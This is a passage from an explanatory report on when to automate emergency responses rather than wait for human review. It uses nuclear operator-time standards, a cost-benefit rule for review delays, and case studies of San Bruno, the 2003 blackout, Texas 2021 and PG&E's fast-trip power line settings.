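| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Between once in 10 and once in 100 years | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 6 | 26 |

According to Lee and colleagues, these intervals are estimates at the 95 percent probability level, so they are meant to cover all but the slowest responses. But in 1995 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that the agency not use the standard to decide when to automate, because its technical basis was not available for review. The committee repeated this concern in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The current edition of the standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times.

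Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has a simpler rule. Under its 2024 guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*, safety should not depend on an operator's action for about 30 minutes after the control room learns that a safety system is needed. Any action needed sooner should be automatic. Operators may start a safety system early, but the design should prevent them from cancelling one that is responding correctly.

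ONR acknowledges that it did not get the 30 minutes from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule exists because people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. A plant can argue for less time when the task is simple. ONR's example is a crane driver who, like the person watching the factory robot, only has to stop the machine.

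Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean nuclear engineering company, think 30 minutes is too cautious for common events. For a break in one particular pipe, operators at several Korean plants are assumed to start acting after 30 minutes, while the NRC allowed 10 minutes for the American design those plants are based on. A round number is easy to apply, but it can be much longer or shorter than a particular task needs.

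Measured times can also mislead if the test leaves out the most difficult conditions. In 1996, the Salem Unit 2 plant in New Jersey changed its procedure for switching the source of its emergency cooling water, which gave operators less time. The plant assumed they would have 11.3 minutes after a small pipe break. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) reported that the plant lacked adequate evidence for the most difficult case, in which a valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so nobody had timed crews on the extra steps. The analysis also left out plausible operator mistakes. Boeing's simulator tests had a similar gap.

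Even a good drill can leave out some causes of delay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) guidance on fires lists possible delays such as locked doors, stiff valve wheels, smoke, noise and people getting in each other's way. A panel of experts suggested allowing twice the time measured in a drill, although the NRC does not require this. *Response times of nuclear power plant operations* (Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky, 1982) compared experienced operators in simulators with operators in real events. In these preliminary data, responses in the simulator were generally faster and varied less. A company that relies on simulator results may therefore underestimate both the typical response time and how far slow responses exceed it.

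### Why an average is not enough

Suppose the gas company measures its engineers' response times and finds a median of 4 minutes, so half are faster and half are slower. The deadline is 5 minutes. To judge whether that margin is safe, the company also needs to know how widely the times vary.

Response times usually have a long tail, because a person can't be much faster than the median but can be much slower. A *lognormal* distribution is a common way to describe this. It means that the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. If their standard deviation is 0.5, about two-thirds of responses take between 2.4 and 6.6 minutes. The chance that a response takes longer than 5 minutes is:

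P(T > 5) = 1 − Φ(ln(5/4) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(0.446) ≈ 0.33

Here, T is the response time and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. About a third of responses miss the deadline, even though the median response time is 4 minutes and the mean is about 4.5. The company would need a deadline of about 9 minutes to include 95 percent of responses. A deadline of 8 minutes, twice the median, would still leave 8 percent late.

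Nuclear risk analysts do a similar calculation. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a method that uses the median response time and the time window to estimate the chance that a crew doesn't respond in time. The NRC's *Detailed Quantification of Fire Human Failure Events* separately counts the delay before the first sign of trouble and the time needed to carry out the action. If these leave too little time, analysts set the chance of failure to 100 percent.

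A company can reduce late responses by making people faster or more consistent. In the example, cutting the median response time to 3 minutes would reduce the late share from 33 percent to 15. Leaving the median at 4 minutes but halving the standard deviation to 0.25 would reduce the late share to 19 percent. Training that helps only the slowest engineers might therefore be worthwhile even if it barely changes the median.

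The example also shows that a regulator who tests every crew will probably detect frequent slow responses but may miss occasional ones. If a plant has five crews and each has a one-third chance of being late, all five will pass only about 13 percent of the time. If each has a 5 percent chance of being late, all five will pass 77 percent of the time. Passing is therefore weak evidence that slow responses are rare, so the regulator has good reason to require a margin as well.

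### A rule for waiting

Even when a person can respond in time, waiting for them may do more harm than good. Suppose an automated system is ready to take an emergency action, and a company must choose between letting it act immediately and having someone review the action first. The choice depends on seven quantities:

- p is the chance that the automated action is wrong.
- r is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action.
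- L is the loss avoided by catching it.
- h is the harm per minute of delay in a real emergency.
- t is the length of the review in minutes.
- f is the chance that the reviewer mistakenly vetoes a correct action.
- M is the extra cost of a mistaken veto.

Review helps if the action is wrong and the reviewer notices. The chance of both is p·r, so the expected benefit is p·r·L. If the action is right, which has a chance of 1−p, the review causes h·t of harm through delay. The reviewer may also veto the correct action, which adds f·M on average. Review is worth it when the benefit is greater than the cost:

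p·r·L > (1−p)(h·t + f·M)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the automated action is wrong 10 percent of the time (p = 0.1) and the reviewer catches half of the wrong actions (r = 0.5). Each catch avoids a loss of $100,000 (L). The reviewer also vetoes 5 percent of correct actions (f = 0.05), at an extra cost of $20,000 each (M). Each minute of delay in a real emergency costs $2,000 (h).

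The expected benefit of a review is 0.1 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $5,000. A one-minute review costs 0.9 × ($2,000 + $1,000) = $2,700, so it is worthwhile. A ten-minute review costs 0.9 × ($20,000 + $1,000) = $18,900, so it is not. A review breaks even at about 2 minutes and 17 seconds.

A longer review might catch more errors, so a company should estimate r separately for each review length it is considering. With these numbers, however, a ten-minute review would not be worth the wait even if the reviewer caught every error, because the benefit would rise only to $10,000.

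The value of review also depends on how accurate the automation is. If the system improved until only 5 percent of its actions were wrong, the benefit of a one-minute review would fall to $2,500 and its cost would rise to $2,850. The company should then stop reviewing these actions in advance, even though the reviewer would be as good as before.

The rule assumes that delay does no harm when the automated action is wrong. This assumption can be wrong when there is a real emergency but the system has chosen the wrong response, such as closing the wrong valve. The minutes spent on review then also delay the right response, and the company should count that harm against waiting. The rule also ignores the cost of keeping a reviewer on duty.

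### Which quantities are hardest to estimate

The chance of a wrong action, p, is the share of the system's actions that are wrong. It is easy to misjudge because it can be high even if the system rarely makes a mistake. Suppose a gas valve closes wrongly once a year, and a real leak occurs once in ten years. Over ten years, the valve will close wrongly ten times and correctly once, so p is about 91 percent. Records of past closings can help estimate p, but real leaks may be too rare for the estimate to be reliable.

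The reviewer's chances of catching an error (r) and of vetoing a correct action (f) are probably the hardest to estimate. A company can plant errors in drills, but people in a drill expect something to happen, and surprise slows them in a real emergency. The result also depends on which errors the company plants. Boeing's simulator tests left out the alerts that accompany the real failure, so they could not show how often pilots would catch it.

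The harm per minute, h, is hard to measure because nobody delays the response to a real emergency to find out. Engineers can model a gas leak or an overheating reactor, but the results depend on details such as the leak's size. L and M are often easier to measure, since companies know what an outage or a damaged machine costs. Both depend heavily on whether people can undo the action, which is also a useful way to sort an AI agent's actions.

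A company can use the rule with uncertain numbers by working out which values would change its decision. In the example, a one-minute review is worth it only if the reviewer catches more than 27 percent of wrong actions. The company doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 40 or 60 percent. But if a hurried reviewer might catch only 20 percent, the company shouldn't assume that a review is better than none.

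### When harm jumps at a deadline

The rule treats every minute of delay as equally harmful. This may be reasonable when a leak is steadily ruining stock in a warehouse, but gas in a basement may do no damage for several minutes and then explode. For this kind of emergency, the company should replace h·t with q·D, where q is the chance that the response comes too late and D is the harm that follows.

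This can make waiting less harmful or much more harmful. If a tank will overflow in two hours, a ten-minute review does almost no harm because q is close to zero. Near the deadline, a few extra seconds can be disastrous. ONR calls this a "cliff edge" effect and considers it good practice to test whether any foreseeable delay could cause one.

Suppose an explosion would cost $1 million and the deadline is 5 minutes. If engineers' response times follow the distribution described earlier, about a third of reviews finish too late. The expected cost of lateness is then 0.9 × 0.33 × $1 million, or roughly $300,000, while the benefit of review is still only $5,000.

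Faster engineers would not solve the problem, because a mistaken veto also leaves the gas flowing, so M is now about $1 million as well. If engineers still veto 5 percent of correct closings, those vetoes alone have an expected cost of $45,000, even if the review takes no time. Closing the valve automatically just before the deadline if nobody has answered would remove the cost of late responses, but not of mistaken vetoes. Review would be worth it only if engineers mistakenly vetoed fewer than about one in 180 correct closings.

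## What happened when utilities waited for people to act?

People may spend a long time finding out that there is an emergency, or working out whose job it is to act, before a reviewer starts work. The rule for waiting leaves out this delay because it assumes that the reviewer starts as soon as the emergency begins. Official investigators have reconstructed three utility emergencies in enough detail to show how people spent the time.

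### San Bruno, 2010

At about 6:11 p.m. on 9 September 2010, a 30-inch gas pipeline burst in a residential part of San Bruno, near San Francisco, and the gas caught fire. Eight people died, and the fire destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70 more, according to the NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire*. The pipeline's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

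Gas was reaching the break from both directions, so someone had to close a valve on each side by hand. The two nearest valves were about 1.5 miles apart. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), two mechanics reported to a company yard on their own initiative 24 minutes into the 95-minute delay and spent the next 31 minutes there. No one set out to shut the valves until 7:06, more than halfway through the delay, when the mechanics left, still without official orders. They closed the southern valve 24 minutes later and the northern one 16 minutes after that.

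The control room staff knew almost from the start that something was wrong. One operator later told investigators that he had known within 7 minutes that this pipeline had broken, and by 6:30 that the break was in a 12-mile stretch. At 6:53, one operator told a supervisor that it was "absolutely" the main pipeline, but two minutes later another still thought that a smaller neighbourhood pipe had broken. PG&E had few pressure sensors on the line and no software to detect a break. The staff were also slow to connect the fire with a problem they already had, a rise in pressure that electrical work had caused at a terminal 39 miles away.

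The control room could not close the two nearest valves, but it could reduce the flow by remotely closing others at a nearby station. At 6:49, the senior coordinator said that the company would keep feeding the break, and that they would lower the pressure if they knew more about what was supplying it. This decision left the gas on while they waited for better information. The control room closed the station valves only at 7:29, when a supervisor who had joined the mechanics asked for it.

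It is unclear who had the authority to decide otherwise. The NTSB found that PG&E had no detailed procedure for a pipeline break and no command structure that put one person in charge. The mechanics acted sensibly, but a company can't rely on employees to show up without being called and act without orders.

### Would closing the valves sooner have helped?

PG&E had considered faster valves four years earlier and decided against them. In a 2006 memo, the company cited industry references for the view that a rupture does most of its damage in the first 30 seconds. It wrote that the length of the fire "has (little or) nothing to do with human safety and property damage". If most of the damage does happen that early, no valve can close in time to prevent it.

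The NTSB replied that the heat released was proportional to how long the gas flowed. The gas from the south burned like a blowtorch, keeping firefighters out of the area while the fire spread to more homes. Because the fire lasted so long, buildings that would otherwise have sheltered people failed.

Both sides could be partly right. Nobody could have prevented the initial explosion by closing a valve, so there was effectively no time to avert that harm. But the fire did more harm with each minute that gas kept flowing, and the memo accounted only for the harm from the explosion. However, the NTSB linked the delay to property damage and increased risk for residents and firefighters, not to particular deaths, so the evidence does not show that faster valves would have saved any of the eight people who died.

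Automatic valves would probably have closed. Pressure at the nearby station fell from 386 to 200 pounds per square inch in three minutes. The NTSB considered that more than enough to trigger an automatic valve on one side of the break and thought one on the other side would likely have closed too. Remotely controlled valves would have helped less. A PG&E manager estimated that they could have saved about an hour, but the gas would still have burned for roughly 35 minutes while people worked out what to do.

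The usual objections to automatic valves are their cost and the risk that ordinary pressure changes will close them unnecessarily. The NTSB pointed to newer valves that learn a pipeline's normal pressure changes. These valves can also alert the control room when they reach their trigger point, so an operator can stop an unnecessary closure.

The NTSB had been asking for standards on rapid shutdown since 1971. Federal rules instead let each company decide whether it needed automatic or remotely controlled valves, as long as it considered certain factors, such as how quickly it could detect a leak. PG&E did not directly discuss any of these factors in its memo.

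After San Bruno, Congress required such valves within two years, according to *Gas Safety Retrospective* (Hall, 2020). Hall, who ran the NTSB's pipeline investigations, told California senators in October 2020 that PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, had still not finished the rule, and that the version it had proposed would not have helped at San Bruno.

PHMSA's final rule, issued in 2022, requires automatic or remotely controlled valves, or an equivalent, on most new and fully replaced gas transmission pipelines at least six inches across. After a rupture, the company must close the valves as soon as practicable, and within 30 minutes of identifying the rupture. The rule does not require companies to add these valves to existing pipelines, and PG&E had laid the failed section in 1956.

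The 30 minutes also start only when the company identifies the rupture. At San Bruno, the deadline would have been about 6:48 if PG&E had relied on the operator who said he knew within 7 minutes, and after 7:25 if it had waited until the staff agreed. This time limit does little about slow diagnosis, which was a large part of the problem.

### The 2003 blackout

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio across the northeastern United States and Ontario. It affected an estimated 50 million people, some of whom had no electricity for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

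The failure began on the grid that FirstEnergy operated around Cleveland and Akron. The company's operators might have contained it by *load shedding*, or deliberately cutting some customers' electricity to keep the whole grid from collapsing. They cut nobody off because for most of the afternoon they did not know they had an emergency.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, traces this to a software failure. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the program that produced alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. Operators received no new alarms, and the company had not set up an alarm to warn them that the alarm system had failed. By 2:54, the main computer running the program and the backup computer had both failed, and each had automatically paged the company's IT staff. The IT staff restarted the main computer at 3:08 and believed they had fixed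 it, but the alarms were still not working, and the staff did not check with the operators.

Three major power lines then failed, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. Each had touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The first was carrying only 44 percent of its rated power. As each line failed, its power moved to the remaining lines.

Other people kept calling with clues. At 2:32, the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), asked about a line between the two companies that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had no record of it. AEP called again at 3:19 to say its own equipment had confirmed the disconnection, and FirstEnergy's operator answered that there had been no alarm, so he saw no problem. At about 3:35, two power plants and another FirstEnergy control centre reported disturbances, and an operator suggested that it might be "somebody else's problem".

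This was an automation surprise in which the alarms stopped working without any indication that they had. The operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy, which would have been reasonable if the alarms had been working. It also gave them a reason to discount the callers, who were right. FirstEnergy's system was still collecting accurate data and sending it to AEP and others, so neighbouring utilities could see more of FirstEnergy's grid than its own operators realised.

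At 3:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, an operator told the IT staff that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating. About three minutes later, the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy still did not declare an emergency.

The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), was supposed to provide a second check. It normally ran a computer model of the grid every five minutes to look for trouble, but that day the model produced an error. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to fix it, forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch. Mostly because of this and missing data about another line, MISO could not reliably tell what another failure would do until two minutes before the blackout began to cascade.

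AEP noticed an overload and at 3:35 asked another coordinator to relieve it by cutting 350 megawatts (MW) of scheduled power sales. This method was meant for slower problems and usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to work. Staff were still checking why AEP wanted such a large cut when the overloaded line failed at 3:41. The Task Force found that the cut would have made little difference.

### How much load shedding would have been enough?

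The turning point in the blackout came at 4:05:57, when the Sammis-Star line disconnected. Using a detailed model of the grid, the Task Force concluded that if FirstEnergy had shed 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before then, the line would have stayed in service and the blackout would not have spread.

This would have been a drastic step, because it was more than a fifth of the area's 6,715 MW peak demand that year. But it was only about 2 percent of the 61,800 MW affected by the blackout.

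A smaller cut would have been enough if operators had acted sooner. The Task Force modelled load cuts of 500 and 1,000 MW made before the third line failed at 3:41. It was not sure that these would have saved that line, which was already hitting a tree, but in its model they kept Sammis-Star in service. The amount needed then grew quickly as more lines failed.

It is less clear how late FirstEnergy could have acted. The Task Force says in one place that by 3:46 it may already have been too late for a large cut, and in another that cutting 1,500 MW at any time before Sammis-Star was lost could have prevented the blackout. If the earlier time is right, the operators understood their situation at about the time they became unable to change it.

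FirstEnergy's operators would also have had trouble carrying out a decision to shed load. Industry rules gave them the authority and the responsibility to do it, but the company could disconnect few customers remotely. Its plan involved calling out staff to switch groups of customers off and on, and was meant for a shortage of electricity, whereas this emergency came from overloaded lines. The operators had learned on the job, without simulator training, and had never dealt with a major disturbance. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding to act in their place.

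### Protecting operators who cut power

An operator who sheds load immediately harms people who can find out who did it. If shedding load works, nobody sees the blackout it prevented. If the operator waits and a blackout follows, some of the blame may fall on a failed computer, a neighbouring company and the weather. Even a well-trained operator might therefore wait longer than the public would want.

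The Task Force recommended that lawmakers and regulators protect operators, both companies and individual employees, from lawsuits when they shed load according to approved guidelines. It also wanted officials to state publicly that shedding load under those guidelines was not a sign that an operator had failed. Without these assurances, it argued, operators might hesitate for fear of liability or retaliation.

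This argument is plausible, but the Ohio case provides little direct evidence for it. FirstEnergy's operators failed to act because they did not know they needed to, not because they feared a lawsuit. Legal protection would have made no difference at 3:30 that afternoon, though it might have at 3:50.

Tying the protection to approved guidelines makes it a form of advance authorisation, because it covers operators only when they cut power within the limits. This gives companies a reason to write good guidelines, but it may discourage employees from taking sensible actions that the guidelines left out, like those the San Bruno mechanics took.

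Federal law now offers a narrower protection. Under *Liability exemptions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Department of Energy does not treat a company's action as a violation of federal electricity rules if the action was necessary to comply with certain federal emergency orders. This helps companies that receive an order, but FirstEnergy's operators would have had to decide for themselves within minutes, before any federal official knew about the problem.

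### Texas, February 2021

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, during a severe cold spell, power plants across Texas were failing faster than operators could replace their output. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had to decide how many customers to cut off. It could import little power because its grid has limited connections to neighbouring grids.

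ERCOT's operators could follow the emergency by watching the grid's *frequency*. Alternating current in North American grids goes through about 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz, and most generators spin in step with it. If customers use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Even a small drop matters, because ERCOT's normal range is 59.95 to 60.05 hertz.

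Low frequency can damage generators, so they have devices that disconnect them automatically. This protects the generator but takes more power from a grid that is already short of it. In Texas in February 2021, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected if the frequency had stayed below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid reliability standards (NERC), concludes that this could have blacked out ERCOT's entire grid. Generators that disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage also helped spread the 2025 Iberian blackout.

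ERCOT had decided in advance when to start cutting off customers. It tracked the spare capacity that could respond quickly to a falling frequency, and its highest emergency level applied if that reserve fell below 1,430 MW. The reserve fell to 1,377 MW at 1:18 a.m. Two minutes later, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut 1,000 MW of demand, and four more orders followed.

| Time of order | New cut (MW) | Total ordered (MW) | Frequency (hertz) |
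|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.944 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 1,000 | 2,000 | 59.820 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 3,000 | 5,000 | 59.496 |
| 1:55 a.m. | 3,500 | 8,500 | 59.306 |
| 2:00 a.m. | 2,000 | 10,500 | above 59.689 and rising |

The first order worked for a few minutes, and the frequency was back at 60 hertz by 1:26. Then, between 1:35 and 1:49, the grid lost more than 3,200 MW of generation, and the second order made up for less than a third of that.

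The frequency fell below 59.4 hertz at 1:51, which started the nine-minute countdown. It reached its lowest point, 59.304 hertz, at 1:54. By then, ERCOT had ordered cuts of 5,000 MW, but total demand had fallen by only about 2,700 MW since the first order. ERCOT gives the orders and local utilities carry them out, so some of the delay came after the decision to cut power.

At 1:55, the frequency rose above 59.4 hertz again. It had been below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, leaving 4 minutes and 37 seconds before the generators would have started to disconnect. Community Impact's *ERCOT Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021) reported that ERCOT gave the same figure. By a little after 2:00, the frequency was back to normal.

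ERCOT's margin was smaller than four and a half minutes suggests. A separate automatic system would cut off customers at 59.3 hertz, starting with 5 percent of demand. For those few minutes, the frequency was low enough to threaten the generators but just high enough to leave this system almost entirely inactive, so the grid depended on people ordering large enough cuts. Another large power plant failure could have pushed the frequency below 59.3 hertz. FERC and NERC could not say whether the automatic cuts would then have saved the grid, because a sudden loss of demand can raise voltage or frequency too far and disconnect more generators.

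A larger cut at 1:45 would probably have kept the frequency further from danger. But ERCOT's operators did not know how many more plants would fail, and every megawatt cut unnecessarily would have left more people without heating on a freezing night. FERC and NERC concluded that the operators had carried out the emergency measures correctly.

Unlike FirstEnergy, they knew they were in trouble, had a written threshold for acting, and could give an order that the utilities were ready to carry out. Their problem was also easier to recognise, because one number, the frequency, showed how close the grid was to failing. In Ohio, the frequency stayed normal until after the cascade had begun, so watching it would not have warned anyone.

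### Who lost power in Texas

Load shedding prevented a total blackout, but it did not put Texas into a lasting safe state. The shortage continued, and by the evening of 15 February ERCOT had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW. Load shedding lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, mostly from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

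Utilities had meant to rotate the cuts so that nobody went without power for too long, but this became difficult because they could not use every circuit. They protected hospitals, police stations and other critical customers, and they had to reserve at least 25 percent of demand for the automatic system. NERC's *Managing UFLS Obligations Service Critical Loads during Energy Emergency* (2022) explains that utilities usually leave these reserved circuits out of manual load shedding, because the automatic system can't cut off a customer who has already lost power. The cuts were so large that few other circuits were left to rotate. Some utilities had to use the reserved circuits, which weakened the automatic protection against another drop in frequency.

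The lists of critical customers also left out most of the natural gas facilities that the investigators surveyed, and these facilities had no other protection from load shedding. Many Texas power plants burn natural gas, and the wells and processing plants that supply it often need electricity. When utilities cut power to these facilities, some produced less gas, which left power plants with less fuel and made the electricity shortage worse.

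Nobody knows how large this effect was, but the lists were not the only cause of the shortage. The cold had started reducing gas production the week before, and storm damage was also cutting power to gas facilities during the load shedding. FERC and NERC say only that load shedding "partially contributed" to the decline.

The gap was still avoidable. ERCOT did not foresee the problem, because it ordered the cuts but left local utilities to choose the circuits. The utilities could have asked gas companies which facilities mattered, as two utilities on the neighbouring grid did during the emergency. Those two either left the facilities connected or confirmed that the facilities had their own generators. The utilities could have made these calls in the autumn, since an operator with four minutes left has no time to make them.

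The Public Utility Commission of Texas has since added categories of critical customers and requires utilities to file their load-shedding procedures. *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding*, a section of the Texas Utilities Code, also requires the commission to set up a system for dividing the cuts among utilities based on each one's past seasonal peak demand. Protecting more gas facilities should make another fuel shortage less likely. But each protected circuit leaves a utility with fewer to rotate, so in a long emergency its other customers may spend more time without power.

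## What happened when utilities let equipment act at once?

PG&E, which took 95 minutes to stop the gas at San Bruno, now cuts off electricity in a fraction of a second when something touches certain power lines, without anyone at the company approving each cut. A branch that falls across a line above dry grass can start a fire well before anyone could react.

### Fast-trip power lines in California

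A *fault* occurs when a branch, a bird or a broken wire gives the current a path it should not have. A switch on the line detects the fault and opens. With ordinary settings, the switch waits briefly before opening so that a fuse or another switch closer to the fault can open first and fewer customers lose power. Meanwhile, the fault keeps giving off heat and sparks.

In 2021 PG&E introduced settings that shorten the wait by turning off the power within a tenth of a second, according to PG&E (2022). The company started with 170 circuits and expanded to more than 1,000 the next year. The settings now cover 46,000 miles of line and about 2 million customers, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). Filsinger, a consulting firm, monitors PG&E's safety under an arrangement that California's utility regulator approved.

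PG&E decides once a day which sections of line should have the settings on, based on the local wildfire risk. If a section meets the criteria, the settings stay on for 24 hours. People therefore authorise fast switching in advance, based on the weather and the season, and the switch then acts on what it measures.

After a fast trip, a crew normally has to inspect the line before power returns. On many ordinary lines, equipment restores power automatically after a moment to test whether the fault has gone. If a branch is still on the wire, restoring power in dry weather could start the fire that the trip prevented. Crews patrol by helicopter, by truck or on foot, mostly in daylight.

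Patrols can miss problems. Filsinger Energy Partners reviewed PG&E's investigations of 39 ignitions from 2025. In five of them, the suspected cause was restoring power to a line that still had a fault from contact with vegetation. PG&E's own analysis for the year found three cases in which a patrol had not worked as intended. Its responses included more training and a search for ways to make complicated circuits easier to inspect.

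### How many fires did the settings prevent?

PG&E reported that ignitions on the 170 pilot circuits fell by 80 percent in 2021, compared with the average for the previous three years. It counted only ignitions in high-risk districts that it had to report to the regulator, meaning those where the fire spread more than a metre. The announcement did not mention adjusting for weather.

The company's leaflet *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* (2025) gives a reduction of 65 percent for 2024. This figure covers a much larger set of lines, but only in conditions where a fire was likely to be destructive, and it is relative to the 2018 to 2020 average, so the two percentages don't show that the settings became less effective. Filsinger Energy Partners' report gives 65 percent in its summary and 69 percent in the main text for what seems to be the same comparison.

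Both figures compare lines with their own past, so they include the effect of everything else that changed. PG&E's weather-adjusted ignition rate had been falling since 2017, four years before the settings existed, and it has stayed near its low since 2022. Some of the improvement since 2018–2020 probably came from other work, such as trimming trees. Comparing similar lines with and without the settings in the same year would be more convincing, but PG&E would have had to leave some dangerous lines without them.

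The settings very likely prevent fires, since a shorter fault releases less energy, but it is less certain how many. PG&E's equipment caused no fire larger than 100 acres in high-risk districts in 2025. Large fires are rare, though, so one year without them is weak evidence of the settings' effect.

### What the outages cost

By early June 2022, circuits with fast-trip settings had had 205 outages that year, and restoring power took about 3.5 hours on average. In 2025, customers affected by a fast trip lost power for an average of 137 minutes. Filsinger Energy Partners found that the number of these outages had stayed roughly stable since 2022, but each affected fewer people and ended sooner.

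Since November 2021, the regulator has required PG&E to report every month on who loses power. For each fast trip, the company must count the customers with medical needs, the schools, the hospitals and the homes that depend on well water. Wells usually have electric pumps, so an outage can also cut off a home's water. But PG&E's *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026) says the company has no list of these homes. PG&E counts only customers who documented their well when they received a generator rebate, so the official count leaves out an unknown number of households.

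The settings are also one reason PG&E's service became less reliable. Not counting major storms and similar events, the average customer was without power for 96 minutes in 2015, 276 in 2024 and 224 in 2025. Filsinger Energy Partners attributes the rise to fast trips, planned wildfire shutoffs like those of 2019, and PG&E's decision to move money from reliability to fire prevention. It treats outages as a safety problem because they can endanger people who need medical equipment or air conditioning and can disrupt emergency services.

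The harm from these outages is hard to weigh against the benefits. The outages happen every year and harm many households a little and a few severely, while most of the benefit may come from preventing one or two disasters.

### Which trips were wrong?

Wrong trips are hard to count because patrols often find no cause. PG&E could not identify a cause for 31.9 percent of its fast trips in 2025. In some of these cases, a branch may have hit the wire and fallen to the ground. The danger would then have been real and the trip correct, even though the crew found an undamaged line.

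PG&E has reduced the unexplained share by 30 percent in four years, partly by comparing the time and place of each trip with lightning records. It attributed 10 trips to lightning in 2022 and 175 in 2025, and says it often listed such trips as unexplained in the past. In 2025 it also flew drones over nine circuits that had many unexplained trips and found 86 problems that needed repair, nearly all of them in the equipment. These findings are a reason not to assume that an unexplained trip was wrong, though they don't prove that the problems caused the trips.

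PG&E's own crews caused 4.5 percent of trips in 2022 and 13.7 percent in 2025, though the company suspects that the true number hardly changed. During planned work, crews sometimes cut off more customers than they expected without realising it, and someone then had to patrol the line for a fault that had never existed. Since May 2024, crews have tested the line where they are switching so they can notice an unintended trip and report it at once.

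A separate PG&E system is designed to detect fallen wires, because the current from a wire on the ground can be too weak to trip an ordinary switch. It caused 217 outages in 2025, and PG&E judged that 45 of them (21 percent) had probably prevented an ignition. In 2024, the share was 15 percent (55 of 360).

Suppose, pessimistically, that four out of five trips are wrong. No person could finish checking a trip before a real fault had done its damage, so waiting for a check would give up the protection in the one case out of five that was real. Under the rule for waiting, even a perfect reviewer would be worthwhile only if an unnecessary outage did more than a quarter as much harm as the average real fault left alone. PG&E's better option is to make wrong trips rarer and less harmful.

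### Retuning the settings

Much of PG&E's retuning has changed when the settings are on. Before 2025, once the risk first became high enough, PG&E left them on for the rest of the peak season on many inland circuits. It now turns them on and off as the risk changes, so a bird that touches a wire on a damp day is less likely to cause a long outage.

PG&E also added 507 devices between 2023 and 2025 that divide lines into shorter sections, so each trip cuts off fewer people. In three divisions, it tried a tool that gives crews weather updates during the 24-hour period. If rain has reduced the risk since the morning, a crew can switch the line back on without a patrol, and the line will trip again if the fault is still there. PG&E used the tool successfully 11 times in 2025. Two outages ended within five minutes, and the other nine averaged 21 minutes.

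On the most dangerous days, however, PG&E is removing the remaining deliberate delay, in a 2026 pilot on 10 circuits. This cuts the total time needed to stop the current from nine cycles (about 0.15 seconds) to four (about 0.07 seconds). The longer time is slightly more than the tenth of a second that PG&E advertised in 2022. The energy released is roughly proportional to the time, so it falls by up to 55 percent.

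The evidence for the pilot is limited. PG&E found that the ignition rate was about 4.5 times as high when the delay was longer than 60 milliseconds, but it based this on only 20 ignitions over four years, 11 of them with the longer delays. Faster switches also give devices closer to the fault less time to act first, so more customers may lose power. PG&E is adding sensors and on-call staff to the pilot circuits to find faults sooner, and it will use the faster setting only when the fire risk is extreme.

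### How voltage gets too high

On 28 April 2025, automatic equipment helped black out mainland Spain and Portugal in less than 90 seconds, cutting power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a 49-member panel to investigate. In its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel calls this the first European blackout to spread through excessively high voltage. The 2003 blackout in Ohio had spread mainly through overloaded lines.

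Voltage is the electrical equivalent of pressure. Spain's main lines run at about 400,000 volts, or 400 kilovolts (kV). If the voltage gets too high, it can damage equipment, so power plants have *relays*, devices that measure the voltage and disconnect the plant when it passes a set level.

Controlling voltage depends on *reactive power*. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without being used up. As Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout*, equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A power line does both:

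reactive power produced by a line ≈ B·V² − X·I²

V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X depend on the line. The first term stays nearly constant because the voltage varies little. The second term, absorption, drops to a quarter when the current halves. A heavily loaded line therefore lowers the voltage, and a lightly loaded line raises it.

The trouble on 28 April began with *oscillations*, in which power and voltage swung up and down across the grid. One series began at 12:03 and another at 12:19. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure, reconnecting power lines to strengthen the network and reducing Spain's exports, and the oscillations stopped. But more lines were now sharing less power, so each carried less current and the voltage rose. Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's grid, had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, large coils that lower voltage by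 absorbing reactive power, because the oscillations had made the voltage too low.

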